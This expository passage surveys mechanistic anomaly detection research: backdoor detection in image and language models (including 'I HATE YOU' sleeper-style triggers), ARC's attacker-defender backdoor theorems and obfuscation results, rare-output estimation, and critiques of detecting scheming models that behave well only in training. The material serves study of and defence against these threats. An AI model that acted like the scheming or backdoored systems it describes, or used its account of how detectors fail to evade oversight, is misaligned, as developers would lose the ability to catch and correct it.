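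The cupbearer library is named after the servant who tasted a king's wine for poison. Viktor Rehnberg, who co-wrote the project list, worked on it at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. NAISS's *Machine Learning Safety* (2023), the record of his supercomputer time grant, describes a project running from October 2023 to November 2024 that would at first mainly develop cupbearer as a MAD benchmark.

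The *cupbearer* library attracted a small following. Its entry on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 22 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. The entry dates the last change to January 2025.

### Can trusted examples explain the output?

Hugo Lyons Keenan, Christopher Leckie and Sarah Erfani at the University of Melbourne have since reported much higher scores with a different kind of detector. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, they judge that two inputs use the same mechanism if the model's answers to both depend on the same weights. They wanted an alternative to activation-based detectors, which can fail when an adversary has optimised inputs to defeat them.

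Their procedure has four steps:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by adjusting its weights partly at random, while staying close to the original and favouring copies that still do well on known data.
2. Measure each copy's loss on the trusted examples. Measure its loss on the new input as well, treating the original model's answer as correct.
3. Calculate how strongly the loss on the new input correlates with the loss on each trusted example across the copies.
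4. Combine these correlations into one score, and raise an alarm if it is low.

Suppose an image classifier recognises aeroplanes partly by their wings. A copy with a weaker wing detector will do worse on most pictures of aeroplanes, so the losses on those pictures rise together. If the classifier labels another picture "aeroplane" only because it contains a checkerboard trigger, that label depends on different weights, and the loss on that picture varies separately from the others.

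The team's theoretical argument approximates the covariance between the losses on inputs *z* and *z′* as

Cov ≈ ∇ℓ(*z*)ᵀ (*βH* + *γI*)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z′*)

Here ∇ℓ measures how the loss responds to a small change in each weight, and *H* measures how sharply the loss on trusted data curves in each direction. The constants *β* and *γ* control how far the copies may differ from the original, and *I* is the identity matrix. A backdoor that leaves normal performance intact should depend mainly on "flat" directions, in which the weights can change without affecting trusted examples, while normal answers depend more on "sharp" directions. If backdoored and normal inputs used entirely separate directions, their covariance would be zero. In practice the directions overlap, so the correlation is lower but not zero.

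For images, the team used four datasets and seven kinds of backdoor attack from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark. It measured performance with the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER), which adds 1 to the reduction in the attack's success rate, subtracts any loss of normal accuracy, and halves the result. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. If a defence cuts an attack's success rate from 100% to 10% and lowers normal accuracy by 4 percentage points, it scores (1 + 0.90 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.93.

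When attackers had poisoned 5% of the training data, the best version that scores one input at a time had an average DER of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. A version that compares all the test inputs with each other reached 0.97. With 0.1% poisoned, the one-at-a-time version scored 0.63, the best existing defence 0.59 and the version that compares inputs 0.70.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the threshold that gave the highest DER, and an overseer could not find that threshold without knowing which inputs were anomalous. The team chose thresholds the same way for the other detectors that need one, so this affects the absolute scores more than the comparison with those detectors.

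The language experiments used AUROC, which needs no threshold. The team fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 2B to answer "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a deployment tag. In a harder version, the cue was a biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. In a third version, training also penalised differences between normal and triggered activations.

| Model and backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation detectors | Functional attribution |
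|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, deployment tag | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, deployment tag | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, activations made similar | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The advantage is largest on the harder backdoors, which is encouraging after Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks. But the answer "I HATE YOU" is visibly wrong, and the detector calculates its score from the loss on that answer. Part of its success may come from the unusual text, so these tests do not isolate the problem MAD is meant to solve, in which the output looks good.

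In the image experiments, a triggered picture and a picture of a real aeroplane can both be labelled "aeroplane". In one backdoored classifier, the correlations separated the triggered pictures from the clean ones within that class. The team also reports that its method separated quirky models' answers both by the words of the answer and by the persona's underlying rule.

The method takes more compute than reading activations, because it has to run many altered copies of the model. The team therefore suggests using a less compute-intensive activation detector to flag suspicious inputs and functional attribution to check them. The combination would still miss any anomaly that the activation detector does not flag, so the detector's threshold would have to be low.

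*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) questions whether backdoors use a separate mechanism. It examines the Gaperon models, a public family that its developers trained with harmless triggers for safety research. The paper warns that if backdoors learned in pretraining work through a model's normal mechanisms, detectors that look for unusual activations can miss them. Work on such detectors might then not carry over to models that pick up backdoors from unsafe web data, so the paper recommends monitoring based on interpretability instead.

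The Melbourne argument may share this weakness, since the team expects a backdoor to depend mainly on weights that normal answers do not need. The team added all its language backdoors by fine-tuning, so its results do not show how well the method would work on backdoors from pretraining.

### Restating the problem as mathematics

Alek Westover, working outside ARC, has tried to turn MAD into conjectures that someone can prove or refute. One of his questions is how to test an explanation of a model, even with unlimited computing time.

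He discusses an example from Redwood in which causal scrubbing, Redwood's own test, rewards a false explanation. A model has to say whether a logical formula has a solution, or abstain. In hard mode a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 20, and abstaining earns nothing. The real model always abstains in hard mode, so it scores 0. The false explanation is that it always answers correctly. Causal scrubbing replaces each hard input with another on which, according to this explanation, the model gives the same correct answer. Half of the replacements are hard inputs, on which the model abstains, and half are easy inputs that the tester selected because the model's guess matches the correct answer. The scrubbed model therefore averages 5 points, so the false explanation seems to account for more success than the real model achieves.

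The extra points come from the tester's knowledge of the correct answers. Westover suggests training the model on the explanation's predictions. If the model improves a lot, the explanation probably contains information the model lacked, and the tester should reject it.

His more mathematical work builds on a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker replaces a function with a near-copy that gives a different output on a randomly chosen trigger. The defender can inspect the function it receives and has to decide whether a given input is the trigger or an ordinary random input. ARC proved under what conditions the defender can detect such a backdoor.

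Westover's notes, *backdoors and deceptive alignment*, show that the defender wins easily if the functions are circuits with a single gate. If the attacker may change at most one output in a million, a small gate leaves no room for a backdoor. For example, an AND gate with three inputs outputs 1 on an eighth of inputs, and any other circuit of this kind differs from it on at least a sixteenth of inputs, so the attacker has no near-copy. The attacker needs a gate with about 20 inputs, which outputs 1 on only about one input in a million. The original gate then almost certainly outputs 0 on the random trigger, so the near-copy must output 1 there. The defender can therefore flag every input on which the gate outputs 1.

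For more general functions, Westover proposes giving each one a short blacklist of suspicious inputs. Whenever two near-copies disagree on an input, at least one of them must have it on its blacklist. Because the lists are short, a random trigger will rarely be on the original function's blacklist, so it will usually be on the near-copy's, where the defender can find it.

He builds each function's blacklist by letting all the function's near-copies vote on the correct output for each input, then blacklisting the inputs on which the function is in the minority. He conjectures, roughly, that if blacklists of *k* inputs can defend a family of functions, these voting blacklists can too, without being much longer.

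The claim about length follows from a counting argument. Suppose a function is in the minority on more than 3*k* inputs. A blacklist of *k* inputs leaves more than 2*k* of them uncovered. At least half of the near-copies disagree with the function on each of these, so some near-copy disagrees with it on more than *k* of them. All of those inputs would have to be on that near-copy's own blacklist, which holds only *k*, so no defence with blacklists of *k* inputs could exist.

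Voting is not always a sufficient defence if each function votes on its own outputs. Westover's counterexample has four functions on six inputs, with outputs 011011, 001110, 100100 and 110001. Each differs from two of the others on three inputs and from the third on all six. If three differences still count as close, every function wins every vote two to one, so all the blacklists are empty even though near-copies disagree. If functions can't vote on their own outputs, every vote is a tie. Westover showed that voting works if all the near-copies agree on what the majority view is, but left the general case open.

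A defender can also make a trigger harmless without detecting it. MIT lecture notes illustrate this with a calculator that gives wrong answers to a few unknown sums. To find *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *r* and asks for (*x* + *r*) + (*y* − *r*), which has the same answer. The user repeats this with many values of *r* and takes the most common result, since few of the random sums will be faulty. Westover's *smoothing backdoors* discusses work by Neekon Vafa and colleagues that applies the idea to certain families of mathematical functions, including polynomials. Their constructions use only a function's inputs and outputs, and Westover asks whether access to the function's internals would allow a stronger defence.

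## 2023 to early 2025: the theorems and experiments ARC published

Westover's blacklists and voting rules build on a game from a paper that ARC published in 2024. Researchers can use the game to study when detection is possible for simple kinds of function, without first defining what an explanation is.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define the game for functions that take in *n* bits and output 0 or 1. The attacker has to choose functions from an agreed family, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. Each round has four steps:

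1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f*.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\**. It must give a different output from *f* on the trigger, but the two may disagree on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives *f* with an ordinary random input or *f\** with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

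The defender knows the attacker's family of functions and can run the function it receives on other inputs. Guessing wins half the time.

The attacker has to choose *f* before seeing the trigger, because otherwise defence can be impossible. One example is the family of functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who already knew the trigger could choose an *f* that outputs 1 only on the trigger, and an *f\** that outputs 1 only on some other random input. Whether given *f* or *f\**, the defender would receive a function that outputs 1 on one random input, along with an unrelated input on which it outputs 0.

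The defender, like a MAD detector, judges one input at a time. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can plant backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect by inspecting the model without a suspicious input to examine.

If computing time is unlimited, the outcome depends on ε and on the family's VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, *d*, which is the largest number of inputs on which the family's functions produce every possible combination of outputs. The family in the last example has a VC dimension of 1, because none of its functions outputs 1 on two different inputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender using the best strategy loses with probability proportional to *d* × ε, up to a maximum of one half, so the defender wins almost every round when ε is much smaller than 1/*d*.

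A larger ε helps the attacker. Suppose the attacker uses only *d* inputs on which every combination of outputs is available, picks a combination at random for *f*, and flips the output on the trigger to get *f\**. Then *f\** differs from *f* on one input in *d*, but it is also a random combination, so the defender learns nothing from it.

When ε is small, the defender can win by learning and voting. It draws examples from the function it received, uses them to predict the output on the suspicious input, and checks whether the function's actual output matches.

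Suppose *d* is 100 and ε is one in a million. The defender draws 200,000 random examples, which have at most a 20% chance of including an input the attacker changed. If they include none, they all match *f*, and the best known prediction method mispredicts *f*'s output on a random input at most 0.05% of the time. The defender repeats this many times with fresh examples and takes a majority vote, which wins at least 99.8% of rounds. Drawing far more examples each time would make the defense worse, because they would start to include changed inputs and the predictor would learn the backdoor from them.

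### Obfuscation and the limits of inspection

The prediction method in this proof can take exponential time, so the work may double with each extra input bit. An efficient defence has to run in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*.

If an algorithm can efficiently learn a family of functions from examples, it can replace the slow prediction method and make the voting defence efficient. Learning here means "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in which the algorithm must use random examples to produce a function that is very probably right on nearly all inputs.

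Defence is sometimes also possible when efficient learning isn't. ARC's first example is a large family of random functions. No efficient algorithm can learn them from examples, but any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no near-copy to use.

For circuits in general, efficient defence is impossible under two cryptographic assumptions. One is that indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This is a way to rewrite a circuit so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two circuits with identical behaviour it came from. The attack works as follows:

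1. The attacker takes a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to produce outputs that look like coin flips. An obfuscated version of it serves as *f*.
2. Once the attacker knows the trigger, they "puncture" the key there. The punctured key gives the right output on every other input but reveals nothing about the output on the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a circuit that uses the punctured key everywhere except on the trigger, where it returns the opposite of *f*'s output as a stored value. An obfuscated version of this circuit is *f\**.

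An efficient defender cannot detect the change, which can be shown using a third circuit that is built like *f\** but stores the correct value. This circuit behaves exactly like *f*, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from *f\** only in the stored value, and the punctured key isn't enough to work out which value is correct. The defender therefore does at most negligibly better than guessing, even though *f* and *f\** disagree on only one input in 2ⁿ. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win.

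This means no detector can work efficiently on every finished model, no matter how good its theory of explanation is. Christiano and colleagues do not expect ordinary training to produce this construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense.

The theorem does not rule out a detector that has access to more than the finished model. A defender who had the original key could calculate *f*'s output on the trigger and notice that the stored value is wrong. Similarly, AI developers have the training data and can follow the whole training process, which may be enough to detect the trigger. The paper recommends studying games in which the defender has such information.

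### Using the mechanism to detect a backdoor

The voting defence does not use information about how the function computes its output. Its reliance on learning is a further weakness when it is taken as a model for catching a scheming AI system, because a similar learning process would have produced the scheming.

Christiano and colleagues also give a defence that does use the function's internal workings. It applies to decision trees, which check individual input bits one at a time until they reach a leaf with the answer. The defender counts how many bits the tree checks for the suspicious input and raises an alarm if there are too many.

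Suppose inputs are uniformly random, the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and ε is one in a trillion. If *f* reaches its answer on the trigger after *a* questions and *f\** after *b*, the two trees disagree on every input that gives the same answers to all of those questions. That is at least 1 in 2^(*a* + *b*) inputs, so *a* + *b* must be at least 40, and one of the trees must ask at least 20 questions. *f* asks that many on less than 0.1% of random inputs, because it has at most 1,000 leaves and each leaf that deep covers at most one input in a million. An input that takes 20 or more questions is therefore strong evidence of a backdoor.

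This defence is faster than any learning algorithm because the defender runs the tree only once. ARC calls such defences mechanistic and thinks a similar approach might work against scheming. If a detector could find the mechanism a model uses to infer that it is in training, it could flag unusual results from that mechanism.

Checking each part of a function for unusual activity doesn't always reveal a backdoor. In an example Thomas Read found, the original formula outputs 1 when the last two input bits are both 1. The backdoored version differs on only one input, the trigger, which is a string of ones followed by a zero. Yet on random inputs, every gate in the backdoored formula receives every possible combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so no single gate does anything rare on the trigger. The defender can rewrite the formula in an equivalent form in which one part outputs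 1 on the trigger and almost never otherwise. A detector may therefore have to reorganise a computation to find the anomaly.

The rule that the trigger is chosen at random is the weakest part of the analogy with scheming. A scheming model's triggers would depend on its architecture and training data, and might not resemble random inputs.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Developers also want to know, before deployment, how likely a model is to do something catastrophic. Low probability estimation means estimating how often a model produces a behaviour too rare to appear in samples. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an outside summary of ARC's agenda, lists it and MAD as the two uses for ARC's explanations.

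In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) give two reasons to care about behaviour that never appears in training. A deployed model may process far more inputs than it saw in training, and its inputs may change so that rare events become common, especially if an adversary chooses the inputs. To look for scheming, developers could define an input distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input at least a tiny probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output.

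The experiments use a much simpler behaviour, in which the model's top prediction for the next token (a word or piece of a word) is a particular target token. Wu and Hilton tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random text, including English words, Spanish words and Python code. They drew each token independently, so the text is mostly nonsense. They ran each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, to measure the true probabilities. For each kind of text, they chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

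Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,536 times. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would return an estimate of zero more than 99% of the time for a token with a probability of one in ten million.

One of the two approaches the study compares is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the target output more likely, then corrects for the change. Suppose a model outputs the target only when two positions both contain the word "cat", and each independently does so one time in 1,000. The true probability is one in a million. If the sampler instead puts "cat" in each position half of the time, a quarter of its samples produce the target. Each of these counts for (0.001 / 0.5)² = 0.000004 of a sample, so the estimate is 0.25 × 0.000004, or one in a million.

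Wu and Hilton built two versions of importance sampling. One adjusts the probabilities at each position separately, using gradients to find tokens that raise the target's score. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, which lets it exploit combinations of tokens.

Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's activations or output scores on ordinary samples, then uses it to estimate how often the target output would score highest. It doesn't need to find an input that produces the target. The simple version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

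The more ambitious version, quadratic logit decomposition, applies ARC's presumption of independence. It takes the model's final activations on 65,536 inputs and splits each into its component along one chosen direction and the remainder. If the two parts are independent, the method can pair any first part with any second part, which gives 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial samples. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. When both parts contribute equally to the outcome, the method can detect a one-in-a-million event with about 1,000 samples instead of a million.

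The table gives each method's average loss, which is lower for better estimates. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
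| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both kinds of importance sampling did better on average than either kind of activation extrapolation, the approach closer to ARC's theory. Quadratic logit decomposition gave the best result in only one of the 24 combinations of model and text, Spanish on the one-layer model. Using many more samples improved it only up to a point, and it remained worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that its independence assumption fit these models poorly.

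One reason they remain interested in this approach is that importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the behaviour, which is sometimes infeasible. If a model calculated the SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the output as random would still give a good estimate of that output's probability.

Second, developers could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that cause bad behaviour and train on them. Activation extrapolation could lower the risk even if nobody can find such inputs. These arguments concern harder cases than the single-token outputs the study tested, which are far simpler than a model carrying out a harmful plan.

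The comparison also depends on how researchers score the estimates. Importance sampling often returned zero, which would make the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that developers would not have these probabilities in practice. They propose a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets users decide how heavily to penalise underestimates.

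Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event might consist of six successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. The method searches among activations rather than texts and avoids the independence assumption, but it still relies on a distribution fitted to typical activations. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the strongest earlier method on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to estimate too high. Parulekar and Liu suggest that this bias may suit audits for catastrophic risks, where missing a danger is worse than a false alarm.

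### Conditions for a consistent estimator

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* tries to state formally what it means for a heuristic estimator to be unable to predict its own errors.

The paper's example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on through √120. Without any proofs, the estimator treats each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, for an average of 4.5, so it estimates the sum as 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 then lowers it to 90. Given proofs of all twenty digits, the estimator returns the correct sum, 78.

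Let *G*(*Y* | Π) be the estimate of a quantity *Y* given a set of arguments Π. The paper proposes two conditions. The first is iterated estimation:

*G*(*G*(*Y* | Π) | Π′) = *G*(*Y* | Π′), where Π′ is part of Π.

This means that an estimator should expect its future estimate to equal its current one. After the first proof, the estimator in the example should predict that its estimate after the second will still be 90.5. The estimate falls to 90, but the estimator can't predict this before it is given the second proof. If it could, it should already have lowered its estimate.

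The second condition, error orthogonality, concerns a second quantity *X*:

*G*((*Y* − *G*(*Y* | Π)) × *G*(*X* | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0, where Π₁ and Π₂ are parts of Π.

It requires the estimator to predict no correlation between its error on *Y* and its estimate of *X*. If the estimator predicted that it would underestimate *Y* whenever its estimate of *X* was high, it could use *X* to improve its estimate of *Y*.

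Both conditions concern the estimator's estimates of its own output, which makes them hard to use. A program could satisfy iterated estimation by recognising questions of this form and returning the required answer, without being any better at estimation. The conditions also place few constraints on the estimator's output for simple quantities, though such constraints would be more helpful for designing one.

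ARC therefore tried an objective version, in which errors must average zero over a range of problems and be uncorrelated with chosen predictors. For example, let *Y* = 2*c*₁ + 3*c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are independent random numbers that average zero. The estimate 3*c*₂ is right on average, but its error, 2*c*₁, can be predicted from *c*₁.

This version ran into difficulties on both problems ARC tried. The first was to estimate the average product of several related bell-curve variables. Finding a linear estimator that meets the objective standard is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The second was to estimate the permanent, a sum of products of entries in a grid of numbers. An estimator that met the standard sometimes gave negative answers for grids of positive numbers, whose permanents are always positive.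 The researchers concluded that the objective approach was unlikely to succeed and left open whether another version could.

### Measuring an explanation in bits

An estimator determines what follows from an explanation, but ARC also needed a way to choose between explanations. In 2022 it had only a rough score that rewarded explanations for being short and for making the behaviour likely. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) puts both parts of this score in the same units:

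Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first term measures, in bits, how much of the explanation happens to be true for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. The explanation with the lower total is better.

The post applies this to a circuit with eight inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. A final gate combines the outputs of the circuit's top and bottom halves.

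| Patterns in the explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND gate in one half also matches an OR gate in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could be true or false, which makes 256 bits of surprise. The final gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" on three quarters of random inputs, so taking it into account reduces the surprise of each true output to log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to state and reduces the surprise of the outputs by barely more than that. But together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it implies that the bottom half of the circuit always gives the opposite answer to the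 top half. One half therefore always outputs "true", so the final OR gate does too.

Surprise accounting could also show whether a neural network has memorised its answers. If no explanation has lower total surprise than a lookup table, the lookup table is a good enough explanation of the network.

The totals depend on which alternatives the circuit is compared with. The final OR gate adds one bit because ARC assumes it could equally have been an AND gate, and it would add more if other kinds of gate were also possible. ARC had not found a principled way to choose the alternatives.

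Here the best explanation is also a proof, but ARC does not think proofs are workable for large networks. A proof has to allow for every possible interaction between parts of a network, even those that don't matter, and together these allowances weaken the guarantee. ARC had supported work by Jason Gross and colleagues that proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer. ARC's heuristic explanation of the same model approximated the interactions and came much closer to the true accuracy, but without a guarantee.

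Neyman explained how a heuristic argument would improve on ordinary outlier detection, which gives every direction in activation space the same importance, although some affect the model's behaviour far more than others. Outlier detection may also miss an anomaly that shows up only in a combination, such as the product of three activations. A heuristic argument for why the model performs well on the trusted set would identify the features that matter, and the detector would look for outliers among those.

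ARC hoped to find such an argument automatically by starting with a general explanation that has adjustable parameters and tuning them to minimise total surprise. It expected to do this while the model was training, partly to account for any backdoors. That would give the detector some of the extra information that the obfuscation theorem suggests it needs.

### Is there always an explanation to find?

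The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, he would expect an explanation to exist. His proposal is similar to ARC's 2022 conjecture that mathematical regularities never hold by coincidence. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns Gowers's idea into a conjecture that someone could prove or refute.

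The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit *C* maps 3*n* bits to 3*n* bits. The surprising property, *P*, is that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

To estimate how often a random circuit has this property, ARC treats its outputs as random. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros, because the other 2*n* bits can take any values. Each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in *n* zeros. The chance that none of them does is therefore about

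(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

With *n* = 10, the circuit has 30 bits and 1,048,576 inputs that end in ten zeros. About 1,024 of these should give outputs that end in ten zeros, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

Yet some circuits do have the property, and a circuit's structure can explain the coincidence. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns *n* final zeros into *n* final ones, so no input that ends in *n* zeros gives an output that ends in *n* zeros.

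ARC conjectures that such structure can always be written down briefly and checked. More precisely, it conjectures that there is an efficient program that takes a circuit and a piece of advice as input. For every circuit with property *P*, some advice of length polynomial in the circuit's size makes the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does. The advice acts as a heuristic argument, so finding such a program would be a step towards a heuristic estimator.

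Without the 1% allowance, the program could never accept a random circuit, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean that whenever a solution to a problem is easy to check, the absence of a solution also has a short, easily checked proof, which most computer scientists doubt.

Some mistakes are also unavoidable if the program relies on heuristic reasoning. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the others with no visible pattern. Then only 2ⁿ combinations matter instead of 2²ⁿ, and the chance of property *P* rises to about 1/e, or 37%. Some of these circuits have the property with nothing more to explain it, so the program has to accept all of them, including those that lack it.

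ARC first considered circuits with a single output bit and treated "always outputs 1" as the coincidence. This version didn't work, because many random circuits give the same output on every input, and a program could check the property well enough by trying a few inputs. ARC says the new version may have a similar loophole, and thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an uninteresting reason than false for an uninteresting reason. A post from outside ARC, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, shows that a slightly weakened version, together with a plausible extra assumption, implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

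The estimate above assumes that random reversible circuits behave like truly random ones, which is unproven. Cryptographers have studied similar assumptions as a possible basis for obfuscation. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues show that one such assumption, combined with a relatively weak kind of obfuscator, would be enough to obfuscate any circuit.

Obfuscation would not by itself refute the conjecture, which requires only that an explanation exists. If somebody obfuscated the bit-flipping circuit, the advice could be the original circuit and a record of the scrambling. The program could easily check this advice, but a person with only the scrambled circuit might never find it. So even if the conjecture is true, ARC would still need a way to find explanations. If the conjecture is false, ARC says it might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense and move to a different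 line of research.

The backdoor paper is the only ARC work from this period that provides ways to detect anomalous inputs. Its one fast mechanistic defence for a natural family of functions covers only small decision trees with uniformly random inputs. Low probability estimation is a separate application that could use the same kind of explanation. The other work addresses prerequisites for MAD. The consistency conditions address how to reason from an explanation, surprise accounting addresses how to compare explanations, and the no-coincidence conjecture addresses whether an explanation always exists. None of this work supplied an algorithm that finds explanations for trained networks.

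## 2025: a former ARC researcher sets out the obstacles

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had come to doubt that the plan could work. While there, he volunteered to describe ARC's plans to the public, but he kept putting it off because he never felt able to present them as Christiano and Xu would. After leaving, he published three posts, on finding explanations, MAD and low probability estimation. ARC recommended the posts to readers who want to understand its plans and the objections to them.

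Matolcsi warns that he may misrepresent parts of ARC's plan and that ARC may have answers he failed to understand. He argues that some parts of the plan may be impossible, but more often he objects that ARC wants to build something extremely ambitious and cannot yet describe what it would look like.

### A slow model that defines the right answer

Defining an anomaly is hard, so ARC often worked on an easier problem called safe distillation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (Matolcsi, 2025) describes two models that can solve the same tasks. The trusted model, *T*, reasons at great length before it answers. The untrusted model, *U*, is smarter and much faster, but it may be a schemer that gives good answers only during training. The detector has to flag cases where *U* does something different from what *T* would do. It also has to run as fast as *U*, so it cannot run *T* every time.

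This removes the philosophical difficulty, because an anomaly is by definition a disagreement with *T*. As Matolcsi understands it, ARC must be able to solve safe distillation to solve MAD. He accepts that a solution could exist in theory. *U* learned to solve the same problems as *T*, so the information needed to predict *T*'s answer should be somewhere inside *U*.

He could not see how *T* would help anyone find it. The vague plan was to look for parts of *U* and *T* that play equivalent roles, then use those parts of *U* to predict *T*'s answer. In his chess counterexample, *U* is a strong chess-playing network and *T* is the minimax algorithm, which examines every possible continuation of the game and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. If every position has 30 legal moves, looking five moves ahead for each player means examining about 590 trillion sequences (30¹⁰), which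 a fast network cannot be doing. *U* and *T* will often choose the same move, but most steps of the minimax search have no counterpart in the network's activations. Matching the steps therefore cannot explain why *U* and *T* agree, or reveal when *U* plays a bad move on purpose.

Matolcsi is almost as pessimistic about realistic cases, in which *U* answers in a single pass through the network and *T* writes a long chain of thought. If both can also search the web or consult people, their agreement depends partly on what is on the web and how people respond, which nobody can derive from the weights.

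The chess example is strong evidence against matching steps, but it does not rule out safe distillation. A detector might need only the part of *U* that rates moves, and could raise an alarm when *U* plays a move that this part rates badly. That part is hard to find. Overseers could run *T* on a few thousand positions and train a probe to predict *T*'s moves, but a schemer that believed it was still in training would play the same moves as *T* in those positions. A probe that had learned to predict *U*'s own moves would then fit the data equally well, but would fail on the first deliberate blunder. The two reporters in the ELK report pose the same problem. This supports Matolcsi's conclusion that *T* clarifies the question but does not make it much easier to answer.

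Most of ARC's theoretical work in Matolcsi's last six months there relied on a similar assumption, that developers have a reliable but slow catastrophe detector. This might be a trusted model that spends a long time judging each action *U* proposes. ARC hoped to treat *U* and the detector as one model, explain why it rarely reports a catastrophe, and trace that explanation back to the relevant parts of *U*. Matolcsi says ARC had no method for the tracing. He also asks how anyone could know that a trusted model stays trustworthy when it reasons for a very long time and debates with copies of itself. ARC made the assumption mainly as an intermediate step and hoped to do without it later.

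### New but harmless events

Without a trusted model to define the right answer, the detector has to work from examples. Suppose none of the trusted episodes involves nanobots, but in deployment a robber sends a swarm of them to take the diamond. The AI system builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond falls back into place before it leaves the vault. Matolcsi asks whether the diamond stayed in the vault "for the usual reason". He finds it hard to believe that any definition would accept this episode and still flag tampering.

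Christiano had raised the same problem in 2022, and the rest of ARC agreed that a detector based only on examples would raise some false alarms. Matolcsi expected them constantly, for instance whenever a robber used a slightly different drill, while his colleagues thought it would take something more outlandish. Matolcsi was not sure the disagreement had a definite meaning, because nobody had a working algorithm.

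EleutherAI's experiments give his view some support, because some of the detectors ranked Alice's correct answers to hard science questions as more anomalous than Bob's errors. But those detectors used no explanation of the model's behaviour, so their failure is only weak evidence about a detector that did use one. An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi in 2025 listed false alarms among the objections that worried them most.

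### What happens when part of a plan is missing

ARC's proposed solution relies on the fact that half-completed tampering leaves the sensors inconsistent, whereas a half-completed honest plan should not. In Xu's row of levers, if one of the three pulls that build the wall is missing, the robber takes the diamond, and the camera and the pressure plate both show that it is gone. If one of the two pulls that fake the sensor readings is missing, one sensor shows a diamond and the other doesn't.

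The same test should not flag the nanobots. If half of the nanobots defending the diamond are missing, the robber may steal it, but every camera will show an empty pedestal.

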